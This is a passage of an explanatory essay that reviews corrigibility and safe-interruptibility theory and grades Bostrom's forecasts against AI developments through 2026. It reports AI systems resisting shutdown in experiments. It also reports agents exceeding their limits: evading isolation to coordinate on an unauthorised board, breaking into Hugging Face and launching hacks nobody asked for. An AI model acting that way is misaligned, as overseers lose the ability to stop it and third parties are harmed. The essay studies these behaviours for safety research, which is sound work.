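The result closest to ordinary machine learning came in 2016, when Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of FHI showed that a Q-learner doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. Programs that use some other learning algorithms can learn to avoid them.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a simple test of whether an agent will avoid being switched off. A warehouse robot can take the shortest route, through a narrow corridor where people often have to switch it off so that it doesn't hit anyone. It can also take a longer route and step on a button that prevents them from switching it off.

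Suppose the short route is worth 10 and the longer one 8, and that people interrupt the robot in the corridor half the time, in which case it gets nothing. These numbers are invented.

| Learning algorithm | How it values the short route | Short route | Longer route | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best actions it could take next | 10 | 8 | Use the corridor and accept interruptions |
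| Sarsa | By what actually happens next, including interruptions | 5 | 8 | Disable the interruptions |

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to groups of programs and gives the definition that Orseau and Armstrong used. A learning program is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. People can interrupt it more often as time passes, but not so often at the beginning that it can't learn. Q-learning meets the definition if the program explores enough.

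The guarantee describes what a program learns eventually, so it doesn't rule out bad behaviour before then. It also requires a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals, according to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), so it doesn't cover a robot that knows where its own off switch is.

The choice of algorithm matters even more for today's systems. Companies usually fine-tune language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model directly towards whatever behaviour earned more reward. These methods are not safely interruptible without changes, and a simple change is only sometimes enough. The reassuring half of the result is therefore about an algorithm that developers mostly don't use to fine-tune language models. Language models may still not learn to resist interruption, since people rarely interrupt them during training in the way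 that the theorem describes.

### Corrigibility after 2015

The 2015 paper on corrigibility has influenced later work more than the other two results. Theorists still start from its list of five requirements and have tried several ways of meeting them.

One early attempt was the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. Suppose the cost-cutting planner thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its managers and a 40% chance of doing 20 worth of damage. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets managers who know the truth decide, they will stop the bad plan, so waiting is worth 6. The planner therefore has an incentive to leave its managers a working off switch. That incentive lasts only while the planner is unsure about the plan, and *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the planner must already be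 trying to do what people want, which is difficult to achieve. The paper instead proposes a way to change any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates to it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI agents usually behave as if their goal were settled, in which case uncertainty won't make them defer to anyone. It also describes Christiano's rival idea that a model might become corrigible and stay that way if training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown.

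Nayebi generalised the negative side of the 2015 result. Suppose the planner can earn at most 10 points a day by working. It can also rewrite its reward so that it gets 21 points every day whatever it does, or shut down and get nothing. Rewriting the reward earns more than working, which earns more than shutting down. Nayebi proved that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements in every setting where an agent has such options and disasters also earn it points. The proof assumes that the agent counts the rewritten points as real ones, which a trained model might not do.

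He then proposed giving an agent five separate scores in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. In a simplified game with one decision, the agent always waits for a person if it can. In longer games, its probability of breaking a safety requirement has an upper limit, even if it has learned the scores slightly wrong. Nayebi thinks the remaining problem is the ordinary machine learning task of teaching a system those scores accurately. MIRI's leaders doubt that training can do this reliably and would say that it is most of the problem.

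Other theorists have tried to include training in the theorem. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that behaves perfectly in every situation it met in training. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward that fits this behaviour. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or keep running.

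If a reward makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the value of being shut down with the value of a state the agent could keep returning to gives a second reward. Both rewards fit the training equally well because neither state appeared in it, but under the second, an agent that cares enough about the future will keep running. With nine such states, nine rewards lead the agent to keep running for every one that leads it to shut down, so it has at most a 10% chance of choosing to shut down.

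Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but rejects the assumption, because networks don't treat every new situation as completely unfamiliar. Someone who has learned not to steal probably won't take an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one, and a model that has learned to honour requests to stop may do the same in a new setting. This is a serious objection to the 10% figure, but it doesn't show how well training will carry over to a situation in which the model is powerful and disobedience would succeed.

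Theory has led to a training method in at least one case. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter life, but try to do well in whatever time they have. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to behave like this in grid-shaped games, and that the networks came close to the ideal on both counts. However, the method can reduce an agent's performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button to lengthen the game and collect ten. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets ten coins, while the neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5. Thorstad thinks developers may be giving up too much performance to prevent behaviour that nobody has shown to be likely in the cases that matter.

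### Do trained models accept shutdown?

Researchers can now test how AI models respond when asked to stop. In the most comprehensive study Thorstad knows of, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen leading models. While working through a list of problems, the models received information that continuing would lead to their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in about nine out of ten runs.

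When Schlatter and colleagues told three models to allow shutdown, two almost stopped resisting it, but the third still resisted often. Even a much stronger instruction did not quite eliminate the third model's resistance. In a separate test on three leading models, a DeepMind team eliminated resistance completely by explaining how to comply. Giving the models a reason for the shutdown also worked.

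The 2015 theory seemed to predict the models' resistance to shutdown. An agent that can better achieve its goal by staying on has a reason to stay on, and these models had a task to finish. A simpler explanation is that the models' one clear instruction was to finish the task, and nobody had told them that the shutdown mattered more. Both explanations predict resistance in the original test, but they differ on what happens when someone clarifies the instruction. A model that values finishing above everything else should keep resisting, while one that is trying to follow instructions should stop resisting.

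Most of the models stopped, which favours the simpler explanation and fits Christiano's idea about training better than the ideal agent described in 2015. The one model that resisted is harder to explain that way, though Thorstad notes that other researchers already considered it unusually risky. Defenders of the theory can add that little was at stake in these tests, whether a model shut down or refused, and that a model might have complied because the situation looked like a test.

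The theory was more useful for identifying what to look for. It predicted that continuing a task could conflict with accepting shutdown, and it gave researchers a list of separate behaviours to test. The tests that Thorstad describes cover only part of that list. They don't show whether a model would make sure that the other agents it starts can also be shut down, a requirement that the 2015 correction failed to meet. AI agents now often start others to help with a task, so researchers could test this directly.

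### New theory and machines that prove theorems

Governments now pay for theoretical work too. In 2025, the British AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that supports experiments as well as theory from fields such as game theory and computational complexity. In one line of work, called debate, two copies of a model argue about an answer and a less capable judge decides who is right. If one copy claims that the planner's proposal breaks no contract, the other might point to a single clause that it does break, and a manager then has to read only that clause. Theorists want to know when honesty is the winning strategy, and what happens if a mistake is spread across so many steps that nobody can point to it.

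MIRI's mathematicians studied how an ideal agent should reason, regardless of how it was built. The debate theorists start with a trained model and a judge of limited ability, and ask what a particular training method would achieve. Their theorems also rely on assumptions, such as how well training works, but engineers can test many of these on existing models.

AI systems that prove research-level theorems should make both kinds of work faster. The skills were scarce in 2016, judging by the outside reviewer's estimate of 20 qualified people. Mistakes may also be easier to catch. Another reviewer that year found several gaps in a MIRI proof, and the mathematician Jessica Taylor had to publish clarifications. Software that checks every step would have found such gaps before publication.

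This makes a well-stated problem more valuable, because whoever states it may soon have a solution, and it makes it less urgent for people to find the proof themselves. By Bostrom's deadline test, a mathematician should hesitate to spend five years on a theorem that a machine could prove next year, unless people need the answer before then.

However, faster proofs won't settle most of the disagreements described here. Thorstad doesn't dispute Krakovna and Kramar's algebra, and a machine could prove many variations of their theorem without making its main assumption more realistic. It would be more useful to have the machine weaken that assumption gradually and find where the conclusion stops following. Experimenters could then test whether trained networks satisfy a version of the assumption strong enough to support the conclusion.

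People would also have to check what the machine had proved. A proof that the planner "accepts shutdown" might define accepting shutdown as stopping its own program within a second of the command. The planner could meet that definition and still leave twenty other agents running on the suppliers' servers.

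## How well did the strategic analyses describe what happened?

By 2012 the best Go programs played like very strong amateurs. Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Superintelligence* that if they kept improving at that pace, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade", or around 2022. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. A blogger's *Book Review* (2026) nevertheless lists this passage among predictions that were "spot on". The prediction could be called a miss by six years, though arguably Bostrom had only extended a trend.

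Anyone who picks a forecaster's claims after the fact can make the forecaster look good or bad. The selection below starts from seven subjects on which the early analyses gave advice: the route to superintelligence, its speed, the number of leading projects, races, instrumental goals, openness and the role of states. It takes one fairly specific claim on each, whether or not the claim has held up. It also includes an eighth claim, about language, because engineers have since come close to meeting its condition. Some bias remains, since anyone choosing in 2026 knows the results, and a different sentence on the same subject might be judged differently.

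| Subject | Early claim | What would support it | What would count against it | Verdict in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | AI is "the most plausible route to superintelligence" | AI far ahead of brain emulation and human enhancement | One of the others catching up | Right so far |
| Language | A machine that understands language like an adult is at most "a very short step" from general intelligence | Other abilities arriving at about the same time | Fluent machines that stay weak at much else for years | Probably wrong |
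| Speed | Going from human level to superintelligence will probably take years at most | AI research speeding itself up | Steady progress even after machines do most of the research | Undecided |
| Leading project | One project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world | A widening lead | Several rivals close together | No sign of it yet |
| Races | Rivals "may accept higher levels of existential risk in order to accelerate progress" | Companies weakening precautions because of rivals | Companies giving up ground for safety | Partly right |
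| Instrumental goals | Agents with different goals will seek the same means, such as resources | Unrequested attempts to gain access or avoid shutdown | Capable agents keeping to the means they were given | Partly right |
| Openness | It narrows the leader's gap, from perhaps two years to a few months | Wide gaps under secrecy | Narrow gaps despite secrecy | Direction undecided, size probably wrong |
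| States | Computing power is "somewhat possible for governments to control" | Governments restricting chips | Chips going to anyone who can pay | Right |

### The route, and the part language played

The wording in the first row comes from *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's 2015 review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had compared AI with copying brains in software (brain emulation), genetic enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks of people and machines. None of these alternatives is nearly as advanced as AI today. Brain emulation has made progress. Sandberg reports that a 2023 workshop found many of the hopes of 2007 had become practical reality, but he still calls the field small and specialised.

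This was a fairly easy forecast, because "AI" covers so many methods. Predicting which kind of AI would work was harder. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts which approaches might contribute most and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of today's systems, each got 40% or less. Brain emulation got 46% among people who had attended conferences on general AI and 0% among the most cited AI researchers.

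Bostrom's claim about language was less accurate. He reported a common view that building a machine that understands language as well as an adult is about as hard as building one with general human intelligence, so anyone who did the former would have done the latter or be close to it. In March 2023, GPT-4 could discuss almost any subject fluently. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that it could do only about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. Nearly three years later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours.

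A defender could say that GPT-4 didn't really understand language, or that three years is a short time in the history of technology. Both replies make the claim hard to test. Some sceptics had relied on the same link between language and general ability. Etzioni (2016), who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that the data didn't support superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon, and cited programs' trouble with simple ambiguous sentences. Models have since overcome that weakness, so it no longer supports his argument, but their progress doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

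### What experts expected

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also asked how likely superintelligence would be within 30 years after that.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
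| Participants in two conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

The combined figure of 2040 is the best known, but it mostly reflects who replied. Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or FHI organised or hosted. The general AI group, whose members already believed in the goal, supplied 72 of the 170 replies and had a median of 2040, while the other three groups all gave dates between 2048 and 2050.

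The experts Bostrom surveyed gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. None existed by 2022, but that is hardly evidence against a 10% forecast. Bostrom thought a 10% chance of still having no such machine in 2075, or even 2100, was too low, though he expected superintelligence to follow human-level machines sooner than the experts did.

Expert opinion on when AGI will arrive has moved less than one might think. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that its expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. Because 2050 is the experts' median date, their chance of it happening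 by then is about half of 80%, or roughly 40%.

That is no earlier than the 2050 date that top authors gave in 2013, but the new definition is much more demanding, since the machine must beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In July 2026, about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. Different definitions explain part of the gap of nearly two decades, but there is no settled expert view to test Bostrom against.

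### Sudden or gradual

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), her notes on Bostrom's fourth chapter, gives his three categories of takeoff, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. He described the rate of improvement as the effort put into the work divided by its difficulty. Effort would rise when investors noticed human-level AI, and again after the "crossover", the point at which the machine does most of the work of improving itself. Difficulty might fall at the same time, for instance if researchers were missing only one key insight.

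Grace wasn't convinced that a project would reach the crossover quickly. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come very slightly sooner. A product speeds up its maker's work noticeably only when it does a large share of that work.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already argued about this at length, in writing and in a debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky thought one system might abruptly improve itself and surpass everyone else. Hanson replied that innovation is spread across many people and firms. He saw intelligence as a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it", as Brundage quotes him. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* goes further and calls a takeoff within hours or days absurd,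 because scientific and engineering projects take longer than that.

The years up to 2026 look more like Hanson's account than Yudkowsky's. Several companies improved their models step by step, at enormous cost, and no obscure team took the lead with a single insight. Hanson was less accurate in expecting progress to come from improving many separate modules. Companies train one general model, and a better model is usually better at programming, mathematics and translation alike, so there is something like one place to improve it. Yudkowsky's central claim is still untested, because it concerns what happens once machines take over the research.

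Estimates of how close that is depend heavily on whose figures one trusts. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities.

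Each of these measurements has a weakness:

- Code is not the same as progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan.
- Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and people supervise that work.
- More than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, as Help Net Security reported.

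An outside test also gave a mixed result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, new models should be improving faster and faster. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in 2024 and has since grown by roughly 14 or 15 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose 17 points, or about 16 a year. The pace stayed close to the same while AI took over much of the companies' programming.

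Under Bostrom's ratio, progress can continue at its old speed even if AI doubles the effective effort, provided the remaining problems become twice as hard. The index also has no natural unit, so a point gained at the top may represent more than a point gained lower down. METR measures the length of task that models can do, which has been doubling every three to four months by recent estimates. This measure could have helped, but METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours, and the best models had reached that level by the spring. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam reads the scores on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat.

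Forethought expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of progress into years or months. No such speedup is visible across science as a whole, though mathematics comes closest. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that software can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Judgments about the speed of takeoff also depend on when one thinks machines reached human level. Someone who thinks GPT-4 was already roughly there can rule out a fast takeoff, because more than three years have passed since then, but if no machine has reached that level yet, it is too early to judge the speed.

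### Leaders, secrets and governments

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), one reader discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even that increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of total output. He also thought other people were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs, and saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities jumped quickly.

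That estimate assumed a small project. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined $725 billion or so in 2026, an average of roughly $180 billion each. A company starting at that level would need only about a 55-fold increase to reach the same total. But its rivals have also grown. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were level in early September 2026 on the index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic moved ahead later that month, but its lead didn't give it anything close to control over the others.

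This closeness fits poorly with Bostrom's guess of a two-year lead under secrecy. When Bostrom wrote about openness, the leading developers published most of their research. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now keep the workings of their best models secret, yet they remain months apart. Secrecy may still have widened the gaps, but this can't be tested, because nobody can observe the same race with full openness. Bostrom also mentioned that secrecy might not widen them much, because staff take ideas with them when they change jobs.

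Bostrom expected computing power to matter more if everyone had the same algorithms, and he thought governments could control it to some extent. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia's forecast in August 2026 assumed no revenue from Chinese data centres. He was less accurate in calling computing power fairly widely distributed. A handful of companies own much of the computing power needed for the largest models, and few firms can make the chips.

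Governments have done less about safety. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September, but it has no legal force. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. These steps are too recent to show whether states will direct the technology or mostly follow the companies.

The best evidence for the early analysis of races is a policy change Anthropic made in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Bostrom expected almost exactly this difficulty in a close race, and it fits the 2013 race model.

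OpenAI's conduct suggests otherwise. After a serious incident in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters. These decisions lost it time against close rivals. However, OpenAI made them only after its own systems had caused trouble, and the model is about precautions that companies take beforehand. Competition clearly puts pressure on safety, but so far it hasn't overridden every other concern.

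### Agents that look for more access

July's incident is also the most striking evidence about instrumental goals. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

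Bostrom's argument predicts behaviour of this type. Nobody gave the agents a final goal of entering Hugging Face, but access to it was useful as a means to something else. The British AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that capability may matter too. The Next Web reported that an early version, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29% of simulated runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These cases and the shutdown avoidance in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence that some real AI systems pursue such means.

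But both cases involved tests of hacking, so the agents were already looking for ways to break in. A stronger test would be to give agents varied, routine jobs, such as booking rooms or sorting invoices, and check whether they still sought extra access. Bostrom also described agents that would protect a final goal indefinitely, and the shutdown experiments gave only weak evidence of such goals. The evidence that agents seek useful means, such as extra access, is much stronger than the evidence that they have lasting final goals.

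### Forecasts and advice

Bostrom's book has a better record as a warning than as a set of predictions. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) argues that a great deal would have to go wrong for the catastrophe to happen, but credits the book with doing more than any other to move concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". People also adopted the book's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, which reappeared in similar words at Asilomar three years later. The principle is a recommendation, so its adoption shows the book's influence rather than the accuracy of its predictions.

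Forecasts of what will happen if nobody acts are hard to grade once people have acted. If warnings about a dangerous race led companies to make an agreement and keep it, the race would never happen, and a later reader might conclude that the strategists had been wrong to expect it.

Some advice proves useful before anyone knows whether the forecast that came with it was right. Bostrom concluded from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 that some protections have to be in place beforehand and work without waiting for a person. In that crash, trading programs reacted to one another's trades and briefly wiped a trillion dollars from American share prices. A large seller had started its program at 2:32 in the afternoon. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts involved for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026,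 and OpenAI found out on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.
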